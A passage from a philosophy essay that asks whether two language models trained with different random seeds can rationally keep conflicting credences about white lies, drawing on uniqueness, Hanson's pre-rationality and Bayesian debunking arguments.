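The error here is irrationality, which is different from falsehood. As Meacham notes, misleading evidence can lead even someone with the only rational prior far from the truth, so B could be irrational and still be right. Permissivists agree that one of the two models is further from the truth, assuming there is a truth about white lies. If Uniqueness is true, at least one of them also has a credence it should not have had on its evidence, which is the kind of error that A should consider under Rational Independence.

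To show that B is the one in error, A would need a reason that doesn't depend on its view of white lies or on the prior behind that view. A random seed provides no such reason, and neither does a choice between two learning rates that yield models equally good at predicting text. The rational credence might also be far from both models' answers. An objective Bayesian who wants to defend A therefore has to show either that A's bias was good or that enough evidence makes it harmless.

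### Is there a neutral prior?

If exactly one prior is rational, something must determine which one. The traditional candidate is a principle of indifference, under which a reasoner should divide her credence evenly among the possibilities when she has no reason to favour any of them.

Bas van Fraassen's example of a cube factory shows why this is difficult. Suppose a factory makes cubes up to 2 centimetres high, and you know nothing else about them. How confident should you be that a particular cube is at most 1 centimetre high? If you spread your credence evenly over heights, the answer is a half. But a cube is at most 1 centimetre high exactly when each face has an area of at most 1 square centimetre, and the areas go up to 4 square centimetres. If you spread your credence evenly over areas, the answer is a quarter.

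The same thing happens with moral rules. With three yes-or-no facts about a lie there were 256 possible rules, so a learner who is indifferent among rules gives the one that permits every lie a probability of 1/256. A learner could instead be indifferent about how many of the eight cases are wrong. There are nine possible answers, from none to all eight, and only the rule that permits every lie makes the answer none, so this learner gives that rule a probability of 1/9. The simple perceptron described earlier is close to this second learner. The second learner is no less even-handed than the first, since it also divides its credence evenly, but among different things. The first learner also could not generalise to new cases.

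Meacham gives the defender of indifference three unattractive options. Requiring reasoners to be indifferent in every respect leads to contradictions. Letting them choose the respect permits almost anything, while requiring one particular respect seems arbitrary. White has replied that the cube example must misdescribe our reasons, because we cannot have equal reason to believe each member of both sets of possibilities. Meacham answers that White never says when reasons are equal, so we cannot use his principle to determine which way of dividing our credence is right.

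Instead of simply appealing to indifference, Rudolf Carnap looked for general principles that would fix the rational credence in any proposition given any evidence, but Schoenfield regards the project as a failure. Meacham leaves open the possibility that many different constraints together rule out all but one prior. A preference for simple hypotheses might be one of those constraints.

### Simplicity as a norm

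Favouring green over grue already looks like favouring a simpler hypothesis over a more complex one. If rationality requires this, the simplicity bias that researchers have measured in neural networks may be a virtue. An architecture with this bias would give a model part of the prior it ought to have, and the fact that engineers chose the architecture for other reasons would not count against the resulting beliefs.

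An example from White (2010), *You just believe that because*, helps to explain this defence. White believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child is called Owen. The memory explains his belief and also gives him grounds for it. An objective Bayesian could similarly say that a model's architecture explains why it expects a simple rule to hold in new cases, and that the rule's simplicity justifies this expectation.

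For this to work, simplicity would have to be a fairly exact standard. Tokhadze says that a prior may reflect how much weight a reasoner gives to simplicity relative to explanatory power, and permissivists hold that rational people can differ on this. The objective Bayesian has to say that only one weight is right. She also has to say how to measure simplicity, and the usual measure, the length of a hypothesis's shortest description, depends on the language in which the hypothesis is described.

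Some people might have no word for green or blue but have "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if someone has observed the thing before the date and green if nobody has. They could say "all emeralds are grue" in a short sentence, but would need a clause about dates to state our hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Pointing out that our definition of "grue" mentions a date does not help, because their definition of "green" does too.

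Small differences between languages can matter a great deal. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description, the rule that condemns white lies and the rule that allows them start with equal probability if their descriptions are equally long, as they did for A. If the language has a convenient term for tact that makes the permissive rule four bits shorter, the odds against the condemning rule are sixteen to one, as they were for B. Four bits is half the space that a computer normally uses to store one letter. A general theorem guarantees that the lengths of descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. That is reassuring when a hypothesis has to account for a vast body of data, but a translation program can easily be hundreds of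 bits long, far more than the difference between A and B.

Some philosophers think that certain properties, such as being green, are more natural than others, and the objective Bayesian could measure simplicity in a language whose words stand for the natural ones. Meacham considers a similar proposal for indifference and points out that the fact that a division is natural doesn't by itself give us a reason to base our credences on it. A network also has something like its own language, made up of the features its architecture makes easy to compute. It would be a coincidence if those features matched whatever distinctions matter morally, since engineers don't select architectures for that.

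Even if we can settle on a language, there is a further difficulty. A language model's architecture favours simple functions from text to predictions about text, which is different from favouring simple moral principles. "Do whatever produces the most happiness" is about as short as a moral principle can be, but a model that applied it would have to predict the consequences of every act it read about. A long list of unrelated taboos is complicated as a moral theory, yet a model could apply it by recognising the names of the forbidden acts.

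People also write about white lies in incompatible ways, since sermons may condemn them and etiquette books may recommend them. The simplest function that predicts all this text well probably identifies the kind of document first and then continues in the same manner, without relying on any single view about lying. An architecture that favours simple functions might therefore produce a model that is very good at recognising genres. If asked for its own opinion, the model may answer according to the genre the question most resembles, and that resemblance is not evidence about whether the lie is wrong.

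Simplicity may not be a guide to moral truth. A physicist can test a simple law against new measurements, but we have no similar record of simple moral theories turning out to be right. Those who believe in several independent duties think the simplest theories are wrong because they leave some of these duties out.

The appeal to simplicity therefore gives a model a reason to trust its architecture's bias about how a text will continue, but much less reason to trust that bias about white lies. If A and B have different architectures that both favour simple functions, anyone making the appeal also has to explain which architecture favours simplicity to the right degree. If A and B differ only in their seeds, the appeal doesn't help decide between them, because they share an architecture.

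### Does evidence wash priors out?

The objective Bayesian can also concede that A or B started with the wrong prior but deny that this matters for long. Suppose both models receive new evidence about white lies that is unrelated to their training, such as reports from people who discovered that a friend had lied to them out of kindness. Suppose also that the reports are independent and that each is three times as likely if such lies are wrong as if they are not. Each report then triples both models' odds that such lies are wrong.

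| New reports | A's odds | A's credence | B's odds | B's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 12 to 1 | 0.92 | 3 to 4 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 36 to 1 | 0.97 | 9 to 4 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 108 to 1 | 0.99 | 27 to 4 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 2,916 to 1 | 0.9997 | 729 to 4 | 0.99 |

After three reports, the gap between their credences has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.12, and both models rate white lies as probably wrong. But A's odds are still sixteen times B's, as in every row. B always needs about two and a half more reports than A to reach the same credence. If each model warned users against white lies only when its credence was above 0.9, A would start after one report and B after four.

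The example assumes the reports are independent. If all three people were repeating the same magazine column, the second and third reports would add nothing, and B would stay at 0.43. Internet text contains a lot of repetition, so a thousand passages condemning white lies may be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments.

Theorems on the merging of opinions make the general idea precise. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the best-known one, about forecasts, in 1962. If two reasoners conditionalize on the same endless stream of observations, and neither gives probability zero to anything the other gives positive probability, then each can be certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close.

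The condition about zero probabilities is stronger than it looks, because it covers claims about the whole stream. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads exactly half the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Both give every finite series of tosses a positive probability, but each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency the other expects, so their forecasts never merge.

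Some convergence results show that a Bayesian's credence in truths is likely to rise as she gathers evidence. Meacham lists further limitations of convergence results. Some results apply only in the long run, and others show only that the Bayesian will believe she is getting closer to the truth. All need substantial assumptions about the evidence, for example that it is accurate and that it discriminates well enough between the hypotheses.

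That last requirement is a serious obstacle for moral beliefs. A theorem about forecasts guarantees that two models will come to agree about what people will write next. They are guaranteed to agree about whether white lies are wrong only if the complete stream of text would settle the question. If "white lies are wrong" and "white lies are not wrong" give the same probability to every possible text, no text is evidence for either. A and B could then make identical forecasts after reading everything anyone will ever write and still have the moral credences they began with. In that case they must have started at 0.8 and 0.2, and the training data contributed nothing to their disagreement or their confidence.

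Text is evidence about morality only if what people write is somehow connected to what is right or wrong. We might assume that people are fairly good at recognising wrongs, so that 60 per cent would condemn white lies if such lies were wrong and only 20 per cent if they were not. One randomly chosen person's condemnation would then be evidence that white lies are wrong, with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. But someone who thinks that natural selection shaped these reactions without regard to moral truth might expect 40 per cent to condemn white lies whether or not they are wrong, in which case the condemnation would not be evidence for either view.

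Different set-ups might lead models to make different assumptions of this kind. Suppose A treats each of three condemnations as favouring wrongness by 3 to 1, while B treats them as irrelevant. A's odds rise to 108 to 1 and B's stay at 1 to 4, so the gap grows from a factor of 16 to a factor of 432. If the models have the same background evidence, then on Tokhadze's premise one of them must be irrational. We cannot tell which one from the premise, and more condemnations would only widen the gap.

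Another, simpler reason for caution is that A and B still disagree after training on the whole dataset, which for a large language model is more text than any person could read. If text were going to remove the effect of their priors on this question, it probably would have done so by then. The remaining difference might mean that the relevant evidence was scarce or that training does not follow conditionalization closely enough for the theorems to apply.

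### Necessary moral truths

Many philosophers think that basic moral principles are necessarily true, which raises a deeper problem for the idea that moral hypotheses might predict different texts. On this view, if torturing someone for fun is wrong, it is wrong in every possible world, so there is no world in which it is acceptable and people write different things as a result. Asking how probable the text would be if the principle were false may be like asking how probable it would be if 7 were not prime.

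The axioms of probability require credence 1 in every logical truth, whatever the evidence. If the true moral principles have the same status, the ideal prior already gives them probability 1, and evidence cannot change it. The ideal credence about white lies would then be either 1 or 0. Neither A nor B would have that credence, and we could tell this about either model from its own credence, without training the other.

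This conclusion is too quick, partly because a necessary truth need not be certain in advance. On the standard view, water is necessarily H₂O, but nobody could have known this without chemistry, and a reasonable person in 1700 could have doubted it. Such doubt doesn't violate the axioms. To get a prior of 1, the objective Bayesian must also say that ideal reflection could establish the moral principles without evidence, as it can theorems of arithmetic.

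The claim that white lies are wrong probably combines a moral principle with an empirical claim about what people prefer. Suppose the true principle were that a kind lie is wrong if most people who found out would rather have heard the truth. Someone with an ideal prior might give this principle probability 1 and still be unsure what most people would rather have heard. The reports from deceived friends would be ordinary evidence about this, because they would be more likely if most people preferred honesty. Enough independent reports could bring A and B to agree if they disagreed only about people's preferences, but if they disagreed about the principle, the reports might settle what people prefer without resolving the moral disagreement.

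One of Meacham's arguments shows how little an ideal prior of this kind would help A. He imagines a theory that requires every reasoner to start with a credence above 0.99 in every true proposition. Different things are true in different worlds, so the theory has to permit different priors in different worlds, which is incompatible with uniqueness. Necessary truths are the same in every world, so a rule requiring certainty in all the true moral principles would be compatible with uniqueness. But Meacham also observes that a rule to believe all and only truths gives us little useful advice. The same is true of the moral rule, because A could comply with it only if A already knew which principles were true.

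Reasoners with limited abilities need a way to handle necessary truths they haven't worked out. Someone who has multiplied 17 by 24 in her head may sensibly be 90 per cent confident that the answer is 408, although an ideal reasoner would be certain. If her friend gets 418, she knows that at least one of them has made a mistake, and they can both redo the calculation on paper. A and B may be in a similar position about the principle behind their views on white lies, but they have no calculation that both would accept as settling it.

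## Can a believer keep a prior once it knows how that prior was chosen?

Even if A and B never find a method that both accept for settling whether white lies are wrong, each can check on its own whether its credence fits its beliefs about where that credence came from. The economist Robin Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turned this check into a condition on rational priors. He starts with the obvious case of someone who is firmly convinced that fleas sing, then learns that her conviction came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. She might well think it irrational to keep that conviction. Hanson suggests that it may be just as irrational to be more optimistic than your sister because of a genetic lottery.

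### Probabilities for priors

To reason about where a prior came from, we need to consider how likely a different one was. Standard Bayesian models don't allow this. They contain a set of possible states of the world, each of which settles every question of interest, and a prior over those states for each reasoner. Each reasoner's prior is the same in every state, so nobody in the model can be unsure what anyone's prior is.

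Hanson therefore replaces ordinary states with pre-states, each of which pairs an ordinary state with an assignment of priors to reasoners. For example, suppose white lies are either wrong or not, and A and B either have their actual priors or have each other's. There are then four pre-states. A pre-prior, written q, is a probability distribution over the pre-states. It represents what a reasoner would think before learning which prior it had, including any beliefs about how genes, upbringings or random number generators determine priors.

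Hanson's condition, which he calls pre-rationality, connects the two kinds of probability. For a single reasoner it says

q(E | p) = p(E),

where E is any ordinary event and the p on the left stands for the fact that the reasoner received the prior p. If you started from your pre-prior and learned only that you had received p, your credence in E should become the credence that p gives to E. Receiving a prior would then work like receiving a piece of evidence.

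One consequence takes only two steps to derive. Suppose you could have received either of two priors, P or P′, and you think E is equally likely in both cases:

q(E | P) = q(E | P′).

By the condition, the left side equals P(E) and the right side equals P′(E), so P(E) = P′(E). This means that if it makes no difference to E which prior you received, both priors must give E the same probability. If they don't, you have to treat which one you received as evidence about E.

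With several reasoners, the left side of the condition includes everyone's priors but the right side includes only your own. Once you know your own prior, you must therefore treat other people's priors as giving you no further information about E. Hanson illustrates this asymmetry with two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who attribute the disagreement to their priors. Each must believe that her own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only in situations where a smaller universe was more likely, and that her colleague's prior tracks the truth only to the extent that it varies with her own. Neither can believe that nature was just as likely to have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe. Yet the ordinary rules of genetic inheritance treat the two astronomers alike, and no gene varies from person to person with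 the size of the universe. Hanson's later post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* sums up what each would have to believe as "my prior had special origins".

This argument challenges even people who reject uniqueness, because Hanson doesn't claim that any particular prior is the right one, and he lets different people have different pre-priors. The condition only compares a reasoner's prior with that reasoner's beliefs about where that prior came from. A could therefore satisfy it with a credence of 0.8, 0.2 or anything else, but not if A thinks that a process unconnected with E decided which of two conflicting priors it would have.

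### A credence chosen by a coin toss

Wei Dai, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, applied the condition to a very simple AI that has a credence about only one thing, whether a certain coin will land heads. Its programmer chose the AI's starting credence by tossing another coin beforehand, setting it to 0.6 if that coin landed heads and 0.4 if it landed tails. The programmer tells the AI all this and assures it that the two tosses are independent.

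Let x be the probability that the AI's pre-prior gives to heads on the later toss. Because the tosses are independent, learning how the first one landed leaves x unchanged. The pre-prior therefore gives heads a probability of x whether the AI received 0.6 or 0.4. Pre-rationality requires x to be 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, which is impossible because x is the same in both.

| Pre-prior | Probability of heads if the AI received 0.6 | Probability of heads if the AI received 0.4 |
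|---|---|---|
| What pre-rationality requires | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Independent tosses, x = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Independent tosses, x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent tosses, x = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two fair coins that match 60 per cent of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Only the last pre-prior satisfies the condition, and it contradicts what the programmer said about the coins. Yet the AI breaks no law of probability. Its credences in heads and tails add up to 1, and it can conditionalize correctly on anything it learns.

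### The same argument with a random seed

A and B, however, reached 0.8 and 0.2 after training on a large body of data. With background information K, Hanson's condition becomes q(E | p, K) = p(E | K), so we can let K be the training data and compare the models' final credences directly.

Suppose the engineers let a random number generator choose between seeds 41 and 42 with equal probability. With these data, seed 42 produces A's credence of 0.8 that white lies are wrong, and seed 41 produces B's credence of 0.2. The generator's choice had nothing to do with ethics, so given the data, the seed is no evidence about white lies. The pre-prior must therefore give "white lies are wrong" the same probability for both seeds, but pre-rationality requires 0.8 for seed 42 and 0.2 for seed 41.

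To avoid the conflict, A would have to think the generator four times as likely to choose seed 42 if white lies are wrong as if they are not. Before learning its seed, A would have a credence of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 that white lies are wrong. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the generator would choose seed 42 is then 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8 if white lies are wrong and 0.2 if they are not. Nothing known about random number generators supports such a connection.

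It makes no difference here whether the seed gave A its own prior or pushed A away from a prior it shares with B. Either way, A's credence depends on the draw, which A thinks has nothing to do with the truth.

People can be in the same position. *Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) describes Fred, whose parents tossed a coin to choose between a liberal and a conservative neighbourhood. Fred realises that he would have reached quite different political views, on essentially the same evidence, if they had settled in the conservative one. If he thinks the coin toss had no connection with which policies are right, he can't satisfy Hanson's condition while his politics depend on the toss.

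An example in LessWrong's *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* is closer to a language model than Dai's coins are. A drunk programmer sets an AI's "optimism" by hitting random keys on the number pad. The scale runs from −100, where the AI expects catastrophe, to +100, where it expects heaven. The AI learns to predict the world accurately, but the setting still skews its views about anything it doesn't know. A seed would have a similar effect on moral questions if all the runs learned to predict text equally well but gave different answers where the data didn't settle the question.

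### Which belief should give way?

The condition reveals a conflict among A's beliefs but doesn't show how to resolve it. A could lower its credence, or decide that the seed is connected with morality after all. It could also keep both its credence and its view of the generator, and say that only the credence it would have had with the other seed was mistaken.

When Dai raised the problem, Hanson proposed that if your pre-prior is consistent and reasonable, you should revise your prior to the credence it implies and treat the prior you received as a mere label. Dai answered that this changes nothing in his example. The AI that received 0.6 will probably have a pre-prior in which heads has a probability of 0.6 however the first coin landed, so it stays at 0.6. Its counterpart stays at 0.4 for the same reason. Likewise, A would keep 0.8 for every seed and B would keep 0.2.

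Dai also suggested a way for the two AIs to agree without communicating. Their situations mirror each other, so the AI at 0.6 can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the AI it might have been would move to 0.5 too. No other number works, because if one AI has a reason to move to 0.55, the other has the same reason to move to 0.45. This method depends on the symmetry of the example, and two seeds that lead to 0.9 and 0.3 do not mirror each other around any obvious number.

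Demski (2018), in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the AI's position, but thinks that Dai exposed a gap in the theory. Hanson says that people should take account of what they have learned about the origins of their priors, for example that chance decides which genes they inherit, but he doesn't say what a prior would have to be like for this information to lead its owner to a better credence. Demski compares the task to designing a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Its designers could give it beliefs that would lead it to repair the damage when it found evidence that a ray had hit a particular memory cell, unless the damage was too great. This works because most of the robot is undamaged and it had sound beliefs to restore. A seed used in fine-tuning may resemble a cosmic ray, since an earlier version of the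 model exists, but a seed that set A's initial parameters doesn't, because A had no beliefs before it.

The AI also has no motive to change its credence if it judges accuracy by its own credences. On the measures of accuracy that Schoenfield favours, anyone with a precise credence expects that credence to be more accurate than any other. But an outsider who thinks the seed had no connection with the truth would expect a model that stays at 0.5 to be more accurate than one with an even chance of ending up at 0.8 or 0.2.

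Demski made a similar point about an example from the discussion of his post, in which each person rolls a die to get a prior for each claim. A roll of one gives a prior of 0.1 and a roll of six gives 0.6, so the average is 0.35. Replacing the rolls with their average removes the scatter but leaves any overall bias unchanged. If error is measured as the squared distance between the prior and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), the average error falls from 0.45 to 0.42 for a true claim and from 0.15 to 0.12 for a false one. The improvement is about 0.03 either way, because it equals the variance of the rolls and doesn't depend on whether 0.35 is a good estimate. Demski thinks averaging is better than doing nothing but worse than a proper Bayesian update.

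Hanson replies to the complaint that he gives no procedure by saying that rationality is too hard a problem to solve all at once, so researchers should collect constraints one at a time. Demski partly accepts this and compares the condition to equilibrium in game theory, which John Nash could reasonably propose without explaining how players would reach one. But he adds that it would count against the condition if nobody ever found a way for reasoners to become pre-rational. I think this is fair, and it means that for now Hanson's argument is more useful for showing that A's beliefs don't fit together than for working out what A should believe.

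A permissivist can also reject the pre-rationality condition, because the laws of probability don't imply it. The condition requires the pre-prior to defer to whichever prior the agent ends up with, just as Reflection required the student with the Oxford letter to defer to her later self, and Schoenfield rejected Reflection when the later self has different standards. The permissivist then has to accept that the AI in Dai's example may keep a credence of 0.6 in heads while knowing that it got the number from an unrelated coin. That seems harder to accept than the case of the woman who grew up in a religious community, perhaps because the AI has no reasons behind its number.

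### Could the other model simply be irrational?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another contributor to LessWrong, offered an example in which a believer seems entitled to ignore the prior it might have had. A lottery gives away kits for building AIs, and each ticket has a 1/1000 chance of winning. Rational Riana wins a kit and builds an AI that gives every future ticket the same 1/1000 chance. If the draw had gone differently, Superstitious Sally, who thinks that tickets she holds are especially lucky, would have won the kit. Her AI would have given her next ticket a 1/10 chance.

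Riana's AI knows all this and knows that the first draw doesn't affect the next one. It therefore violates pre-rationality, which requires its pre-prior to give Sally's next ticket a probability of 1/10 given that she won the kit. The AI thinks the probability should be 1/1000 whoever won. Yudkowsky thinks Riana's AI is quite rational and can say that the AI it might have been is merely irrational. Similarly, he thinks he would have held many less rational beliefs if he had been born in the Dark Ages, and that this is no reason to move his beliefs halfway toward those of his medieval self.

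Hanson conceded that a reasoner violates his condition if it reasonably thinks that a crazy programmer would have given it crazy beliefs. He said his main aim was to show that sane people who share the belief that they are all sane will not knowingly agree to disagree. He wrote the paper to block the common objection that such people can reasonably have different priors.

This concession narrows the argument considerably. If a reasoner may exclude the priors it considers crazy, A can escape the argument by excluding B's. But Riana's AI can exclude Sally's prior without relying on its own opinion of her luck, because lotteries keep records. Over 10,000 tickets, Sally's figure implies about a thousand wins and Riana's implies ten. A has no comparable evidence against B's prior, since both seeds produced equally good predictors of text and nobody has a record of which white lies were wrong.

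A permissivist who defends A by saying that both priors are rational also can't use this escape, because she has already agreed that B's prior is not crazy. Hanson's argument is addressed to people like her. Someone who believes in uniqueness can call one of the models irrational, but the irrational one may be A, and B could make the same accusation against A.

### Where does the pre-prior come from?

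Hanson's pre-prior belongs to an imagined earlier self, which he calls a pre-agent. Demski asks why a condition on the pre-prior should matter to a reasoner that never had one. We could treat the pre-prior as the reasoner's current beliefs about what would have happened if it had received a different prior, but Demski worries that this brings in all the difficulties of counterfactual reasoning. He would like to state the condition using only the reasoner's actual prior. This is hard for the ideal reasoners in Hanson's models, which are certain of their own priors. Such a reasoner assigns zero probability to having any other prior, so the probability of E given another prior is undefined.

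The difficulty seems smaller for A. A language model isn't certain of its own prior or its seed, and it can treat "seed 41 produced me" as an ordinary hypothesis. The engineers are in an even better position, because they don't know before a run which model they will get. Suppose an engineer knows how credences are distributed across all possible runs. Learning the seed then gives her no further evidence about white lies, so she has no reason to move to 0.8 just because the run produced A. Her pre-prior consists of opinions she actually held before the run.

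But a regress remains. A's views about what it should have believed before learning its seed also came from training with that seed. If A has to justify its prior by a pre-prior, it seems to need another prior to justify the pre-prior, and so on. Hanson doesn't require pre-priors to be common, so two people can each satisfy his condition and still disagree if they disagree about how their priors arose. Demski reports that Yudkowsky takes the regress as a reason not to abandon a prior merely because a biased process produced it. Every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so no belief can rest on an endless series of unbiased steps.

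I don't think the regress is equally serious for everything in the pre-prior. The conflict over white lies arises from the belief that random number generators have no connection with morality, and presumably almost any seed would produce a model that believes this. Where all the priors A might have received agree, A can satisfy the condition without supposing that its seed was special. A's belief about the generator therefore satisfies the condition, although its belief about white lies does not. But the pre-prior must also include a credence that white lies are wrong, before any information about the seed is considered. A would probably set this at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and those numbers would again depend on the seed.

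Hanson allows that a prior may depend on the attitudes that genes produce in the average member of a species, but denies that this could justify differences within the species. The equivalent for A would be whatever all the runs of its architecture share. No one drew the architecture at random, so Hanson's argument from symmetry is harder to apply to it. One commenter on Demski's post objected that the average of a species has no special claim to be accurate, and that a species is an arbitrary group. The group of all runs with this architecture and this learning rate may be just as arbitrary.

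### Does the condition apply to values?

Dai thought the reasoning behind pre-rationality proves too much. If we should treat our priors as information that an earlier self receives, perhaps we should treat our values that way too. But values don't change in response to information as beliefs do, so all the people you might have been would need to have the same values, which Dai considered absurd. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world and values are about the person who has them. It makes sense for your values, but not your beliefs about the world, to change when only you change. Demski shares the intuition. He finds it reasonable to average beliefs, but not values, with someone if only genetic chance separates you, though he notes that the distinction between beliefs and values is fuzzy.

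Moral judgments can be read as beliefs or as values. If A's 0.8 is a credence about a moral fact, Hanson's condition applies to it. If A just cares more about honesty than B does, the seed gave the two models different values. Hanson would not object to that, and the debunking argument would have no belief to undermine.

We can't tell from the models' choices which reading is right. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* mentions the general reason, which is that expected utility multiplies each probability by a utility, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Suppose a third model has B's credence of 0.2 that a white lie is wrong. If it gives four times as much weight as A does to the harm of telling the lie if it is wrong, and a quarter as much to the benefit if it isn't, it will make the same choices as A. Hanson separates probabilities from utilities by saying that they mean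 different things. For a language model, we would need evidence of that difference in how it represents and reasons about white lies.

### Truths that could not have been otherwise

Hanson concludes that each person's prior would differ only in situations where the events it forecasts were more or less likely. We can imagine situations where a large universe was more or less likely. But if basic moral principles are true in every possible world, there is no situation that differs only in the moral status of lying to spare someone's feelings.

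The formal version has the same problem. Hanson treats an event as the set of states in which it occurs. If the states are possible worlds and white lies are wrong in all of them, the event includes every state, so every prior and every pre-prior gives it a probability of 1. If white lies are wrong in none of them, the probability is always 0. Neither A nor B could then have the credence we supposed.

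The solution is to let the states represent ways things might be for all the reasoner can tell. Suppose Dai's programmer flips the first coin to decide whether an AI gets a credence of 0.6 or 0.4 that the billionth decimal digit of π is even. The digit could not have been different, but the coin is still no evidence about it, and the two possible credences can't both fit a pre-prior in which the coin is irrelevant. Strictly, an AI that is unsure about a digit of π breaks the rule that logical truths have probability 1. Uncertainty about white lies need not break that rule, because both views may be free of contradiction even if one of them is false in every possible world.

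So the condition makes sense for necessary moral truths if we read "more likely" as a statement about evidence and not about what would have happened. A method can be reliable even about a truth that never varies, so A can't defend itself by objecting that there were no variations to follow. We trust a calculator on multiplication, where the truth never varies either, because its circuits carry out the steps of multiplying and it gives the right answers to many sums that we can check. Drawing seed 42 is not a step in working out whether white lies are wrong. Seed 42 led A towards a necessary truth if white lies are necessarily wrong, but seed 41 did the same for B if they are necessarily permissible, and the draw gives neither model any indication of which is the case.

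## How far should confidence fall?

A's credence of 0.8 may conflict with what A believes about its seed, but the conflict doesn't determine a better credence. To find one, A has to estimate how likely it was to reach its verdict if white lies are wrong, and how likely if they are not. Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* shows how to turn these two estimates into a number.

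### Yeo's three stages

Yeo compares a moral intuition to a medical test result. If a doctor learns that a test is unreliable, a positive result deserves less weight. Similarly, a debunking argument is evidence that an intuition is unreliable, so the intuition deserves less weight.

In the first stage, a person has a prior for a moral claim and has not yet taken her intuition into account. Yeo sets this prior at 0.5. If the claim is true, the probability that she has the intuition that it is true is 0.9, and if the claim is false, the probability is 0.1. In the second stage, she notes that she does have the intuition, and her credence rises to 0.9. In the third stage, a debunker explains where the intuition came from, which changes the two likelihoods. Let T be the probability of having the intuition if the claim and the debunker's story are both true, and F the probability if the story is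 true but the claim is false. With a prior of p, her credence should now be

Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)).

The story affects only how much weight the intuition carries. If someone learns, before seeing any results, that a test is unreliable, she has no reason to change her mind about the patient. Yeo assumes the same is true of morality.

The table applies the formula with a prior of 0.5. All the figures are Yeo's except those in the row marked "added".

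| What the person learns about the intuition | T | F | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that counts against it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| She could easily have lacked it even if the claim were true | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| She might well have had it even if the claim were false | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| The same, but slightly more likely (added) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| She was equally likely to have it either way | equal | equal | 0.50 |
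| She was more likely to have it if the claim were false | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

If the prior odds are even, the new odds are T to F. Lowering T by 0.4 reduces them from 9:1 to 5:1, while raising F by 0.4 reduces them from 9:1 to 9:5. Yeo proves that a small rise in F always reduces confidence more than an equal fall in T, as long as the intuition was some evidence for the claim to begin with. Showing that people would have had an intuition even if it were false therefore debunks it more powerfully than showing that they could easily have lacked it.

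Yeo thinks debunkers are entitled to conclude only that we should reduce our confidence, although many of them conclude that we should suspend judgment about morality. The size of the reduction depends on the two likelihoods and on how much weight the person already gave the intuition. Someone who had already discounted it correctly need not change her credence, and someone who had discounted it too heavily should become more confident. For instance, if A had assumed that seeds decide every moral verdict at random, and then learned that nearly all runs agree about white lies, it should give its own verdict more weight, unless it suspects a bias that all the runs share.

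### Prior or intuition?

Yeo borrows the philosopher Marc Lange's idea that a prior is a "free move" in an argument, a starting point that both sides grant without further justification. The debunker's story changes T and F but not the prior. It can therefore remove the difference between A and B only if we treat their set-ups as affecting their intuitions rather than their priors.

Suppose we treat the set-ups as affecting the priors. A started at 0.5 and B at about 0.06, and the data multiplied both models' odds by four. If a debunker shows that the data were worthless as evidence, A goes back to 0.5 and B to 0.06. Their odds still differ by a factor of sixteen because the effect of the set-ups remains.

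Suppose instead that both models start with 0.5 confidence that white lies are wrong. A then has the intuition that they are wrong, and B has the intuition that they are not. If a model has a 0.8 chance of forming either intuition when it is correct and a 0.2 chance when it is not, A ends at 0.8 and B at 0.2, as before. But if they learn that a random seed decided which of them got which intuition, T and F are equal and both models should return to 0.5.

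These two descriptions give the same credences until the debunker makes the argument, so we can't tell from the credences which is right. Yeo provides one reason to prefer the second. A debunker would not grant an opponent a convenient prior, and Yeo thinks an opponent who relies on one is only stipulating the problem away. B could not assume 0.06 without a reason, but A would also need a reason for 0.5. Yeo cites the principle of indifference, but its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as we saw, so the two sides might not agree on any prior that can be assumed without argument.

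Yeo also requires an intuition to be separate from the final credence, since a person can have an intuition and still think it is probably wrong. Some language models can do something roughly equivalent by producing an immediate verdict and then reasoning about it before answering. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for the explanation first changed more than a fifth of verdicts, so reasoning can affect the answer. But A's reasoning is not an independent check on its immediate verdict, because the same seed shaped both.

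### Evidence of a mistake

A still needs some basis for its estimates of T and F. Vavova asks whether we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. She rejects the stricter principle that we must revise a belief whenever we lack good independent reason to think we are *not* mistaken. Nobody can have such a reason for every belief, because a sceptic can always describe a situation, such as being a brain in a vat, in which all our evidence would be misleading.

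In one of her examples, a woman in an experiment watches a video, reads some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell her that half the videos contained subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw them reached the conclusion the cues favoured. She should lose confidence, because there is a 50 per cent chance that she saw the cues. An experimenter who thinks "I might have been primed too" need not lose confidence, because she has no evidence that she was.

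By this standard, A need not lower its confidence just because another seed might have given it a different opinion. To justify lowering it, A would need evidence that seeds affect opinions like this one. The PolyPythias runs provide a little, since they often gave different answers to science questions, and training B would provide much more.

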